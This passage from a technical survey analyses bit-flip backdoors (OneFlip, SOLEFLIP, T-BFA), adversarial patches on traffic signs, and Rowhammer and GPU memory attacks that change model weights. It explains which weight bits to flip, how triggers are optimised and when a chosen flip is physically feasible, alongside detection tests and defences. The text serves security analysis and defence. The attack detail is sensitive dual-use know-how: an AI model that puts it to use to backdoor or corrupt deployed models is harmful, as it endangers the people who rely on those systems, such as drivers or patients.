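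*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), a newer paper on language models and vision-language models, comes closer in method. It examines the pattern of inputs that each single flip affects and concludes that a drop in accuracy doesn't fully describe a flip's effects. Its experiments don't target a class, but sorting the affected inputs by class would give the measurement an image-classifier audit needs. The paper also found that flipping bits chosen on a language model at the same positions in a matching vision-language model, without a new search, cut that model's accuracy by at least 50% in relative terms. If image classifiers behave similarly, an attacker could look for a critical bit in a public model and flip the same bit in a private model built from it.

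The terminology makes relevant experiments easy to miss. *ObfusBFA* uses "targeted" both for attacks on one class and for attacks that need a trigger. Zehavi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of only three attacks on natural images of chosen classes, and T-BFA wasn't among them.

T-BFA's chart for ResNet-20 is the direct evidence that a single flip can make a model mislabel a whole class of unaltered images, but it covers only one small 8-bit network and one data set. None of the studies named here reports a single flip that does this without reducing accuracy on the other classes. Such flips should be possible in full-precision models, based on the arithmetic of negative last-layer weights and biases, but demonstrating one would require results for every class before and after the flip.

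The table compares the main results. All of these attacks use unaltered images.

| Attack | Unaltered images | Changes | Number format | Success on the source | Effect on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bias attack, Liu and colleagues | Yes | One bias; number of flips unclear | Floating point | 100 of 100 images; class not stated | Accuracy of 60.0% afterward |
| Gradient descent attack, Liu and colleagues | Yes | 198, probably parameters | Floating point | 100 of 100 images; class not stated | Accuracy of 81.66% afterward |
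| T-BFA one-to-one, ResNet-20, nine pairs | Yes | One flip | 8-bit | 500 of 500 images | From about 92% to 65–76% in eight pairs |
| T-BFA stealthy, ResNet-20, best pair | Yes | 12.2 flips on average | 8-bit | 99.3% of images | From about 92% to 88.3% |
| T-BFA stealthy, VGG-11, real memory | Yes | Two flips | 8-bit | 98.6% of images | From 91.3% to 80.6% |
| T-BFA stealthy, ResNet-18, hen to goose | Yes | 27 flips | 8-bit | 25 of 25 images | From 69.2% to 59.4%, all classes included |
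| Scattering one person, Zehavi and colleagues | Yes | Over 364,000 weights | Floating point | 97.4% of pairs | From 99.35% to 99.32% |
| Merging two people, Zehavi and colleagues | Yes | Over 364,000 weights | Floating point | 94.8% of pairs | From 99.35% to 99.30% |

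## Triggers and adversarial patches compared with class-wide failure

T-BFA's single-bit flips made a network mislabel one class but also reduced its accuracy on the other nine. The one-bit backdoors of 2025 leave nearly all ordinary images correctly labeled, because the wrong label appears only when someone also adds a trigger to the picture. An adversarial patch changes only the picture. Any of these attacks can make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but they affect different pictures, so a test that detects one can miss the others.

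### OneFlip: one weight and a trigger made for it

OneFlip, Li and colleagues' backdoor for full-precision models, changes a last-layer weight that feeds the target class's logit. The attacker looks for a positive weight whose exponent field has a 0 in the highest bit and exactly one 0 among the other seven. Flipping the second 0 makes the field 01111111, or 127, so the new weight is at least 1 and less than 2. For example, a weight of 0.75 becomes 1.5.

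Only certain weights fit this pattern. The flip doubles weights from 0.5 up to 1, multiplies those from 0.25 up to 0.5 by four, and multiplies those from 0.0625 up to 0.125 by sixteen. A weight of 0.2 doesn't fit, because its exponent field has two zeros below the top bit. Suitable weights are still common. Li and colleagues found 789 among the 5,120 last-layer weights of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with at least 69 for every class, and 57,574 among the 768,000 of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with at least 30 for every class. An attacker can therefore choose any class as the target.

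The attacker flips each suitable bit in a copy of the model and discards the flips that exceed the 0.1-point limit on lost accuracy described earlier. A program then designs a trigger to suit each remaining weight. It blends a pattern into the picture, with a mask that controls how strongly the pattern shows at each pixel:

new pixel = (1 − mask) × old pixel + mask × pattern

The program adjusts the pattern and the mask, but not the network, to make the feature that the chosen weight multiplies much larger than all the other features. A penalty on the mask keeps the trigger faint. Increasing the penalty makes the trigger less visible but also weakens the feature.

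In the researchers' illustration, the trigger raises the feature from 0.1 to 10. The weight is 1.5 after the flip, so together they add

10 × 1.5 = 15

to the target logit, which is usually enough to make it the highest. The trigger also raises the feature's contribution to every other class. A class with a weight of 0.2 on the same feature would gain about 2. The target wins because its weight on that feature is now much larger than any other class's.

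A weight of 10 and a feature value of 1.5 would give 15 with a much weaker trigger, but one flip can't turn a small weight into 10. The feature value of 10 is only illustrative. Li and colleagues chart the average value that their CIFAR-10 triggers produced on a scale that ends at 1.5. Unless they rescaled the values, real triggers changed the label with a much smaller push than 15.

The trigger works on images of any class. In Li and colleagues' slides, the backdoored model labels all the speed limit signs, from 20 to 120 km/h, as stop signs once they carry the trigger.

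### Why an ordinary image keeps its label

Suppose the target is "speed limit" and the flip raises its weight on the feature from 0.75 to 1.5. On an unaltered stop sign where the feature is 0.1, the "speed limit" logit rises by 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.075. The stop sign keeps its label unless the "speed limit" logit was already within 0.075 of the "stop" logit.

A flip of this kind raises the weight by less than 2, so it can't mislabel an image whose gap to the target class is at least twice the feature's value. Ordinary images usually meet that condition because the attacker has discarded the flips that caused errors on clean images. Someone auditing for class-wide misclassification should look closely at those rejected flips, because any that mislabel a single class and little else are what the audit is meant to find, even though they are useless for OneFlip.

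Li and colleagues tested the flip and the trigger separately and together. The last three columns give the share of all test images that received the target label.

| Data set and network | Accuracy before the flip | Accuracy lost, in points | Flip only | Trigger only | Flip and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 10.24% | 14.26% | 99.96% |
| GTSRB (43 German traffic signs), VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 3.27% | 4.57% | 99.35% |
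| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 1.27% | 1.36% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 0.11% | 0.65% | 99.33% |

The "flip only" column is the most relevant to class-wide failure. On CIFAR-10, a flip that did nothing would score about 10%, and one that redirected a whole class to the target would score about 20%. The average OneFlip flip scores 10.24%, far below the 20% level. The CIFAR-100 result is similar: the average is 1.27%, and redirecting a whole class would give about 2%. These are averages over many weights, so they don't rule out an occasional flip that does much more.

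Across the four pairs, the average success rate was 99.6% and the average accuracy loss was 0.06 points. The attacker had 1,024 clean images in every case, though on CIFAR-10 using 4,096 images instead of 32 strengthened the feature only slightly. Finding the weights and triggers took about 24 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network and three days for the ImageNet one. (The researchers also made the flips in physical memory.)

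In an additional test on an ImageNet ResNet-18, OneFlip succeeded on 99.84% of images with the trigger and lowered accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, or about 30 of 50,000 images. The network correctly classifies about 34 of the 50 images in an average class, so getting that whole class wrong would lower accuracy only slightly more. The errors are probably spread across many classes, but the researchers don't report them by class.

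### SOLEFLIP and quantized models

Earlier bit-flip attacks that used triggers worked on quantized models and needed roughly ten to a few hundred flips, according to Li and colleagues' comparison. SOLEFLIP, which Li, Luo and Zeng published later in 2025, needs only one flip. They tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, using several networks that included a vision transformer. On average, 98.9% of images with the trigger received the target label, with a high of 99.9%. The average loss of accuracy on images without the trigger was 0.0%.

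Li and co-authors specify in their supplement that SOLEFLIP needs a bit that changes from 0 to 1. If SOLEFLIP raises a weight of the target class, as OneFlip does, the flip can add at most 64 steps to an 8-bit weight. With a scale of 0.005, a weight stored as 20 would become 84, which raises its actual value from 0.10 to 0.42. That adds 3.2 to the class's logit when a trigger has raised the weight's input feature to 10, but only 0.03 when the feature is 0.1.

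So a quantized model can be vulnerable to a one-bit backdoor even if no single flip can remove any of its classes. The safety limit calculated earlier from the scale covers only ordinary images.

### Preparing a model to fail on one image

The training-assisted attack by Dong and colleagues uses neither a trigger nor an altered image, but the attacker has to influence the model before the victim receives it. The attacker might work for the company that trains the model or upload a model to a public collection.

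The attacker starts with an ordinary quantized network and adjusts the last-layer weights of two classes to produce two versions of the model. The version to be released labels a chosen image correctly, while the malicious version gives that image the target label. The optimization favors accuracy on other images in both versions and penalizes every bit in which they differ, so the attacker later needs to flip very few bits to turn the released model into the malicious one.

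Dong and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 chosen images on each of four networks, in 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The attack needed between 1.02 and 1.18 flips on average and succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. It needed so few flips mainly because the networks had been prepared. When they adapted T-BFA's search to the same task, it needed 38.3 flips on an ordinary 8-bit ResNet-18 but 1.01 on the prepared one.

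The method doesn't carry over easily to floating-point weights. When Li and colleagues adapted it to 32-bit models, it needed more than 5,000 flips on each of their four networks.

Although the aim is to mislabel one image, the flip can affect many others. On an 8-bit VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.43% in the released model to 89.03% after an average of 1.04 flips, a net loss of 340 correct labels out of 10,000. A single flip in this attack either lowers a weight of the source class or raises one of the target class. Because VGG-16's last-layer features are never negative, lowering a source-class weight can cause new errors only in the source class. Losing 340 of its 1,000 test images would substantially, though only partly, suppress that class. Dong and colleagues don't break the errors down by class, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

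The researchers also tried to mislabel several chosen images at once. Two images took 2.12 flips on average and lowered accuracy to 85.35%, while four took 6.17 and lowered it to 75.59%. The researchers attribute the difficulty to conflicts between the goals, especially when the images' source and target classes overlap. Sending a whole class to one target would involve fewer such conflicts because every image needs the same kind of change. The flip count for four images is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many flips a whole class would take.

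### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch leaves the network unchanged. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a printable pattern that causes a classifier to report a chosen class when placed in a scene. *PatchCleanser*, a 2021 paper on defending against such attacks, credits them with introducing the idea.

To make the patch, a program pastes it into many training images at random positions, sizes and angles. It then adjusts the patch's pixels to maximize the average of

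ln P(target class | image with the patch)

over all these images and placements. T-BFA raises the same quantity by flipping bits. Here the weights stay fixed and only the pixels inside the patch change.

OneFlip's trigger needs a flipped weight because its designer optimizes it to raise only one feature. An adversarial patch works with the original weights because it can raise every feature that favors the target class and lower those that favor other classes. Brown and colleagues explain that the patch is so effective because it is more prominent to the network than any real object. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one correct label, so the network learns to respond to the most prominent object.

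In the researchers' demonstration, VGG-16 labeled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After they put a printed sticker beside the banana and photographed it again, the network labeled the image a toaster with 99% confidence. They also pasted patches into random ImageNet images, using 400 images for each patch size. A patch trained on four networks could fool a fifth. An ordinary picture of a toaster was much less effective than the patch.

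Those 400 images came from a collection of 1,000 classes, so about two-thirds of the classes probably didn't appear in any one test. The results show that the patch works across varied scenes, but they can't measure how well it works on every image of a particular class.

### What "universal" means for a patch

Researchers call such a patch universal because it can work on many images, but unlike a class-wide flip, it affects only images that contain it. If someone removes the sticker, the next photograph of the banana gets the right label, because nothing in the network has changed.

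The attack can fail even when the patch is in view, so *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, overstates the effect when it describes the patch as causing an error whenever it is present. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping their printable sticker within 20 degrees of vertical. When they tried the patch on a phone app they hadn't used in training, it worked only if it filled a large part of the picture. *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on testing patches in reconstructed scenes, points out that a printed patch can't be adjusted to changes in distance, viewing angle and surroundings after someone puts it up.

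A patch can also redirect only chosen classes. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which introduces a benchmark for testing classifiers against patches, mentions a method for making such patches. Researchers have used semi-transparent stickers on cameras in other attacks. If an attacker put a class-selective patch on the camera lens, every picture would contain it, and the operator would see something very like class-wide misclassification. To end the failure, the operator would need to clean the lens rather than reload the weights.

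### Patches on traffic signs

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, designed patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign and leave its number or symbol visible. Their program lowers the logit of the correct class without targeting a particular wrong label. They also try to match the sign's color and texture, which makes the patch harder for drivers to notice.

The researchers tested four classifiers on 265 pictures of Chinese traffic signs, five from each of 53 classes. All four had labeled every picture correctly before the attack. The highest success rates across 100 rounds of optimization ranged from 80% to 92%, depending on the classifier. These rates are probably somewhat optimistic because each is the best result from many rounds. Five pictures per class are also too few to establish that a patch works on all signs of one kind.

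For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from several distances and angles. They report that the attack stayed effective. But they cropped each photograph before giving it to the classifier, so the test did not include finding the sign in the scene, which a car has to do.

Attacks can be much less effective against a complete driving system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems and found success rates well below those in the original papers. However, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims strong results against commercial systems with newer patches that resemble roadside logos or graffiti.

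### OneFlip against a universal perturbation

An adversarial example is an input altered to make an unmodified model give a wrong answer. One type is a patch, and another is a perturbation, which is a small change spread across the whole picture. Most perturbations work only on the picture they were made for, but a universal perturbation is one pattern meant to work on many pictures.

Li and colleagues compared OneFlip with targeted universal perturbations because both are meant to make a classifier assign any image to one chosen class. They used 1,024 clean images to make each perturbation, as they had for the trigger.

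| Data set and network | Universal perturbation | OneFlip |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 44.15% | 99.96% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 28.54% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 34.38% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 56.28% | 99.39% |

(The ImageNet figure for OneFlip is 99.33% in the paper's main results. The difference is too small to matter.)

The comparison is between attackers with different powers. Someone using a universal perturbation only has to alter the picture, while OneFlip also requires changing a bit in the computer's memory. The researchers don't give the size limit they set for the perturbations, which matters because a stronger perturbation usually succeeds more often. They also didn't include patches in the comparison, which can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. The results are good evidence that one flip makes a faint trigger far more reliable, but they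 don't show that OneFlip outperforms adversarial examples in general.

### One stop sign in four attacks

In this invented example, an undamaged classifier gives a stop sign logits of 9 for "stop", 3 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". The feature the attacker plans to use has a value of 0.1 on this picture, and its weights are 0.2 for "stop", 0.75 for "speed limit" and 0.1 for "yield". The trigger changes only this feature.

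| Case | Network | Picture | Stop | Speed limit | Yield | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip only | 0.75 becomes 1.5 | unaltered | 9.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | stop |
| Flip with trigger | 0.75 becomes 1.5 | feature raised to 10 | 11.0 | 17.9 | 2.0 | speed limit |
| Patch only | original | sticker beside the sign | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | speed limit |
| Perturbation for this picture | original | faint change to many pixels | 5.9 | 6.2 | 1.0 | speed limit |

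The attacker needs both the flip and the trigger to change the stop sign's label. The flip alone leaves the label unchanged, and with the trigger alone, "stop" would still score higher than "speed limit", at 11.0 to 10.4.

To make the perturbation, a program follows the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to the pixels, while a limit on the change to each pixel keeps the result close to the original. The perturbation only has to push this one picture over the decision boundary, and the "speed limit" logit ends up barely ahead. The same pattern might do nothing to another photograph of the same sign. Brown and colleagues cite an extreme case where changing one pixel was enough to fool a classifier on most CIFAR-10 images, though the attacker could not choose the wrong label. Unlike a one-bit weight attack, this changes the picture and leaves the weights alone.

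In all four cases, the classifier should correctly label a second, unaltered photograph of a stop sign. Under a class-wide flip, such as the earlier one that sends the "stop" logit to about −10^37, it mislabels both photographs even though no one has altered either.

The next table compares the four attacks that can make the classifier mislabel the sign. It includes a class-wide flip instead of OneFlip's flip without a trigger, which has almost no effect.

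| | Class-wide flip | Flip with trigger | Adversarial patch | Perturbation for one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | The memory that holds the weights | That memory and every picture to be mislabeled | The scene or the camera lens | The picture before it enters the classifier |
| Inputs that fail | All or nearly all unaltered images of the source class | Images of any class that contain the trigger | Many images that contain the patch | The altered picture |
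| How long the effect lasts | Until something reloads or overwrites the weight | As long as the flip remains, but only when the trigger is present | As long as the patch is in view | Only when the classifier receives that picture |
| Evidence left behind | One wrong bit in memory and a run of errors in one class | One wrong bit in memory and triggers in any saved pictures | The patch itself, also visible in saved pictures | Small pixel changes in the saved picture |
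| Test that reveals it | Ordinary labeled images on the running model, counted by class | Comparing the weights in memory with a clean copy | The same scene with the patch covered or removed | A new photograph of the same sign |

Counting errors by class will usually miss a one-bit backdoor, since ordinary images keep their labels. Comparing the weights with a clean copy finds both a backdoor flip and a flip that causes class-wide failure, but can't detect a patch or a perturbation. An operator who runs only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

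After a deployed classifier mislabels a stop sign, the operator can narrow down the cause with two quick tests. One runs the saved picture through a clean copy of the model, and the other runs new, unaltered pictures of stop signs through the model using the weights now in memory.

If the clean copy labels the saved picture correctly but the weights in memory mislabel most of the fresh pictures, a class-wide flip is the likely cause. If both tests give the right labels, the error probably required both the weights in memory and the saved picture, as with a trigger. The training-assisted attack gives the same result, but the saved picture is unaltered. If the clean copy repeats the mistake and the fresh pictures are labeled correctly, the problem lies in the saved picture, which may contain a patch or a perturbation or may simply be hard to classify.

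The operator has to copy the weights out of memory before restarting anything, because a restart usually reloads the model from disk. Reloading repairs the flipped bit and removes the evidence needed to tell these cases apart.

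## Whether the chosen bit can be flipped in real memory

Researchers made most of the single flips described so far in software, by editing one bit in their own copy of a model. On a deployed machine, an attacker has to change the contents of a memory chip without write permission, usually with Rowhammer. Whether an attacker can exploit a critical bit therefore depends on the memory as well as the model.

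### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A computer's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every cell regularly, typically every 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4 modules. The cells sit in rows, and the chip activates a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighboring rows and makes their cells leak faster. If a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that it reads as the wrong bit. The next refresh then preserves the wrong value.

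Access permissions don't prevent this, because the program only uses its own memory. Newer chips are also easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of activations needed for a first flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 to 10,000 in DDR4. Since DDR4, chips have included a defense that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors early, but researchers have repeatedly got around it.

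### Five conditions for a chosen flip

To flip one particular bit of a weight, an attacker needs all of the following:

- Shared hardware. The attacker's program has to run on the machine that holds the weights and use memory close to them. On a graphics card, both users' data must be in the same bank, one of the blocks into which a memory chip is divided.
- A susceptible cell. Most cells never flip, however hard a program hammers the rows beside them.
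- The right direction. Leakage can only discharge a cell. Some cells store a 1 as a charge and others store a 0 that way, so a given cell normally flips in one direction only. Of the eight flips that Lin and colleagues found in the GPUHammer tests, six went from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. Setting the top exponent bit of an ordinary weight takes a flip from 0 to 1.
- The weight in that place. Operating systems hand out memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and a weight normally keeps its position within its page. The weak cell therefore has to be at the same position in the physical page that the weight occupies.
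- No ruinous flips nearby. Hammering flips every weak cell it disturbs enough, and the others may hold weights too.

Li and colleagues tested the hardware side of OneFlip on two machines and found 22,918 flippable cells. A 4-kilobyte page has 32,768 bit positions, and a flip at each can go in either direction. If the cells were divided equally between the machines and spread evenly over positions and directions, each machine would have only about a 16% chance of having a cell that matched the position and direction of a particular flip.

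OneFlip avoids this problem because many different bits would work. Every class in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has at least 69 suitable weights, and under the same assumptions 69 weights would give about 12 matches on average. An attacker suppressing a class in a full-precision model might have a similar choice, since several of the class's negative last-layer weights could work. An attacker who needs one particular bit would usually find no suitable memory cell for it.

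### ROBBIN and the flips nobody chose

This estimate covers only the cell the attacker wants. Roy and Wang object that weak cells are sparse, differ from chip to chip and flip along with cells the attacker doesn't want to change. They cite a figure of 0.05% for the share of vulnerable cells. They measured three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules from different makers and used the measurements to test OneFlip on two full-precision CIFAR-10 networks.

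| | SK Hynix module | Micron module | Samsung module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with at least one flip | 7.1% | 36.7% | 60.9% |
| OneFlip on ResNet-20: images with the trigger that got the target label | high | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| OneFlip on ResNet-20: accuracy on ordinary images (90.2% before) | little changed | 77.7% | 64.2% |
| OneFlip on VGG-16: images with the trigger that got the target label | 77.3% | 85.6% | 70.1% |
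| OneFlip on VGG-16: accuracy on ordinary images (93.3% before) | 75.2% | 52.5% | 66.7% |

(The page percentages are out of about 262,000 pages. That is one gigabyte, so they probably describe an eighth of each module.)

In OneFlip's own tests, accuracy fell by an average of 0.06 points. Here it fell by at least 18 points in four of the six combinations and by 12.5 points in a fifth. In the sixth, ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, it fell only a little.

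The comparison of success rates is somewhat unfair to OneFlip, because Roy and Wang gave every method a trigger of the same size in the same corner, while OneFlip normally spreads its trigger over the picture. The change of trigger can't explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, which carry no trigger. Roy and Wang say VGG-16 was damaged more because its pages hold more weights, but a 4-kilobyte page holds 1,024 32-bit weights in either network. The difference probably depended more on which weights the extra flips hit.

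The risk from stray flips rises quickly with their number. In most of the networks that Hong and colleagues surveyed, setting the top exponent bit of a random weight did serious damage more than 40% of the time. As a rough estimate, if stray flips fall evenly across the 32 bit positions, each has about a 1.25% chance of doing such damage. The chance that at least one does is about 12% with ten stray flips and about 47% with 50.

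ROBBIN, Roy and Wang's own attack, uses every flip a module will produce as part of the backdoor. On all three modules, about 90% of images with the trigger received the target label, and ordinary accuracy stayed above 83%. But the attack took far more than one flip, using between 70 and 434 in the 8-bit models, or roughly four to 20 on each page it hammered.

The trigger alone also caused much of the mislabeling. On ResNet-20, it produced the target label for 62% of images in the undamaged 8-bit model and 49% in the undamaged full-precision one. ROBBIN limits the loss of overall accuracy without checking individual classes, so it could have damaged one class more than the others. On CIFAR-10, a five-point loss in overall accuracy amounts to as many images as half a class.

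A simulation can flip one bit without changing any others, but a physical attack can do this only if the target bit is stored in a weak memory cell and no other cells flip with it. To show that a physical attack flipped exactly one bit, researchers would have to compare all the weights in memory before and after hammering. The closest physical result to class-wide misclassification is T-BFA's test on VGG-11, which took two flips and also harmed other classes.

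### Integrated graphics and shared memory

Many laptops and small computers have a graphics processor (GPU) that shares main memory with the central processor. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, showed that a program on the central processor can damage weights that the GPU then uses. They tested one machine with an Intel Core i7-8700, its built-in UHD 630 graphics and 8 gigabytes of DDR4. They don't state whether ECC was on, and neither does Roy and Wang's paper.

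The attack installed backdoors in three CIFAR-10 networks, each in an 8-bit and a full-precision version. Between 84.4% and 90.2% of images with the trigger received the target label. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.5 to 11 points, and the attack used 70 to 1,701 bit flips. The results do not independently support ROBBIN, because Wang and colleagues built their backdoors with its method, and their figures for the 8-bit ResNet-50 are identical to those in the ROBBIN paper.

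The attack also assumes that the attacker can pause the classifier's process and read its model file. On Linux, an ordinary user can't normally pause another user's process, so running the classifier under its own account should make this version of the attack harder.

### Graphics cards with ECC off

A separate graphics card has its own memory, and the computer copies the weights there before inference. Flips in main memory after that don't change the copy. For several years researchers had demonstrated Rowhammer only on main memory, but in 2025 Lin and colleagues used it to flip bits in a separate card's memory.

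The GPUHammer tests produced eight bit flips in four memory banks of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Each flip was in a different row. The same tests produced none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. Error correction (ECC) was off on all three GPUs.

The researchers then used the A6000 flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights, whose original accuracies ranged from 57% to 80%. For each of four flips, they moved the model in memory 50 times so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit top exponent bits and reduced every network's accuracy to about 0.1%, the level of guessing. The other two hit mantissa bits and had almost no effect.

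One physical bit flip can ruin a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. But the researchers didn't choose which weight the flip hit or try to make the classifier mislabel one class. Some less damaging placements may have hurt only a few classes, but the paper gives only the worst overall accuracy.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary program read and write all of the memory on an A6000 with ECC off. They did this by flipping a bit in the page tables, which record where each program's data is and which memory it may use.

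They used that access to change one instruction in a mathematical library that the classifiers call. Accuracy in the same five networks again fell to about 0.1%, and running time changed by less than 7%. The weights did not change, so a checksum of them would not have detected the attack.

Such access removes most of the conditions for flipping a chosen bit. The weak memory cell has to match a bit in a page table rather than a bit in a weight. Once that page-table bit flips, the attacker can write any value to any weight, including flipping the one bit that makes the classifier mislabel a whole class. Lin and colleagues didn't try this in the GPUBreach work, but the access they obtained would allow it.

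### What ECC stops

ECC adds check bits to each block of data. On the A6000, according to Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, one byte of check bits protects 16 bytes of data, which is four 32-bit weights or sixteen 8-bit ones. The outcome depends on how many bits in a block are wrong:

| Wrong bits in one block | What happens on the A6000 |
|---|---|
| One | The card corrects the bit and the program continues |
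| Two | The card detects an error it can't correct, stops all programs within about 10 milliseconds and needs a reset |
| Three | The card can mistake the error for a single wrong bit, change a fourth bit and continue |

Error-correcting code (ECC) corrects a lone bit flip in a weight. It protected the A6000 against the GPU attacks that came before GPUThor, because those attacks produced too few flips for two to be likely in one block.

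GPUThor produced far more flips. With ECC off, it caused about 18,000 to 94,000 in four banks on each of four cards. The A6000 had 57,247 flips, and 53 blocks had two, so ECC would have corrected about 99.8% of the flips.

With ECC on, the researchers recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four of the A6000's memory banks. They used such errors to corrupt page tables and gain administrator rights on the host computer. The preparation took four days and the final step took under two minutes. With ECC off, the whole attack took about a minute. They didn't attack a model in either case.

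Once an attacker can write to memory this way, ECC no longer protects the weights, because the card computes new check bits for whatever the attacker writes and an altered weight looks valid. ECC on this card blocks a direct one-bit attack on a weight, but not every way of changing it.

The evidence about graphics cards is specific to the models tested:

| Attack | Flips | No flips | ECC | Effect on a model |
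|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | A100, laptop RTX 3080 | Off | One flip ruined overall accuracy |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, L4 | Off | Changed library code ruined overall accuracy |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, A30, L4, L40, RTX 4090, laptop RTX 3080, Ada versions of the A2000 to A6000 | Off; also on for the A6000 | No model attacked |

A card's chip family doesn't reliably predict whether its memory bits can be flipped. Lin and colleagues write that GPUThor worked on every GDDR6 card they tested from one Nvidia family. But their appendix lists the laptop RTX 3080 among the cards without flips, although it belongs to that family and, according to the GPUHammer paper, has GDDR6 memory. A card without flips may still be vulnerable to a different attack, and untested cards may or may not be vulnerable.

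### Changing weights through management hardware

An attacker may not need Rowhammer. In October 2026, Scripps News reported in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that researchers at Eclypsium, a hardware security firm, had remotely changed the weights of a language model on an Nvidia platform. In one test, a user with chest pain got advice from the altered system to stay at home instead of going to the hospital.

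The attacker generally needs network access to either a data processing unit (a chip that helps run a data center) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing a server remotely). Certain security settings also have to be off. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNN that the company had found nothing in the scenarios that the industry didn't already know about, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack.

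The tests didn't involve an image classifier, and Scripps News doesn't say how many weights the researchers changed. They matter here because an attacker with direct write access doesn't need weak cells, so a server that is safe from Rowhammer could still be exposed to a change in one chosen weight.

### How long the change lasts

Reloading the model from disk removes a Rowhammer flip, because the flip exists only in working memory. But the weak cell remains, so an attacker who still has access can repeat the flip.

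Restarting the classifier may not restore the correct weights. Operating systems keep recently used files in an area of memory called the page cache, and the classifier in the BridgeHammer tests used its weights directly from there. If the damaged page is still cached, the restarted program could receive it again. Rebooting the machine forces a fresh read from disk.

If the model file itself is changed, every reload brings the damage back. An attacker can edit the file before the owner downloads it, as in the face-recognition attack by Zehavi and colleagues. Someone with administrator rights, which both GPUBreach and GPUThor can provide, could replace the file on the server. A temporary flip can also become permanent if the service saves its weights from memory, for example after further training. The new file then contains the wrong bit, so a checksum made from that file won't detect the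 error.

### Questions for the owner

The owner of a deployed classifier can find out most of what matters without hammering any memory:

- Who else can run programs on the machine or the graphics card? Include other customers, other containers and any service that runs code from users. If nobody else can, a Rowhammer attacker first has to break in some other way. Ask also who can reach the server's management hardware.
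- Which memory holds the weights during inference? Record the exact module or card, and whether the GPU has its own memory or shares the computer's. Results for another module, even one from the same maker, don't settle whether this one is vulnerable.
- Is ECC on? Check the running system, because a card that supports ECC may have it switched off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, and the provider they used for GPUThor gave customers no way to turn it on. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%.
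- How long do the weights stay loaded? A service that loads its model once and runs for months gives an attacker more time to cause a flip, and the flip can then affect months of images. Ask too whether anything saves the weights from memory back to a file.

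## Protecting and monitoring a deployed classifier

An operator can try to prevent a bit flip, limit its effect, detect it or restore the weights afterward. No single measure does all four. Researchers have tested most defences against attacks that lower overall accuracy, so a defence that does well in those tests may still allow a flip that makes the classifier mislabel one class.

### Preventing a flip

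Running the classifier on a machine that nobody else can use removes the shared hardware that Rowhammer depends on. But the operator gives up the savings from sharing, and the machine is still vulnerable to laser attacks, compromised management hardware and accidental memory errors.

On a shared machine, software can keep different users' data apart in memory. Abumandour and colleagues list three systems that do this. ZebRAM surrounds every row of data with guard rows, which slows the machine. RIP-RH and Citadel physically separate the memory of different processes, and Citadel needs 7.2% more memory on average. The researchers expect all three to stop Rowhammer attacks between processes but didn't test them. Guard rows fail if hammering can reach across them, and attackers have flipped bits from two rows away. Two other systems, CATT and SoftTRR, protect only the operating system's memory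 and page tables, so they leave the classifier's weights exposed.

*ObfusBFA* periodically moves the weights around in memory, so that an attacker's list of positions goes out of date. This doesn't stop an attack that can use almost any flip, but it should work better against an attacker who wants to remove one chosen class, because that requires flipping particular bits.

ECC corrects a single flipped bit in a weight, even if an attacker chose that bit. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, or 12.5% more memory. *BARE-AI* calls such codes ineffective against flips that an attacker has chosen, but that is true only if the attacker can put several flips in one block. Correcting more errors takes proportionally more check bits. ECC also can't protect the weights from someone who has gained direct write access to memory, as GPUThor's developers did.

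### Limiting the effect of a flip

In 2019, Hong and colleagues tried capping the values that pass between layers. One version replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which never outputs more than 6. Another set each layer's cap at the highest value the layer had produced on validation images. Neither version required retraining the classifier.

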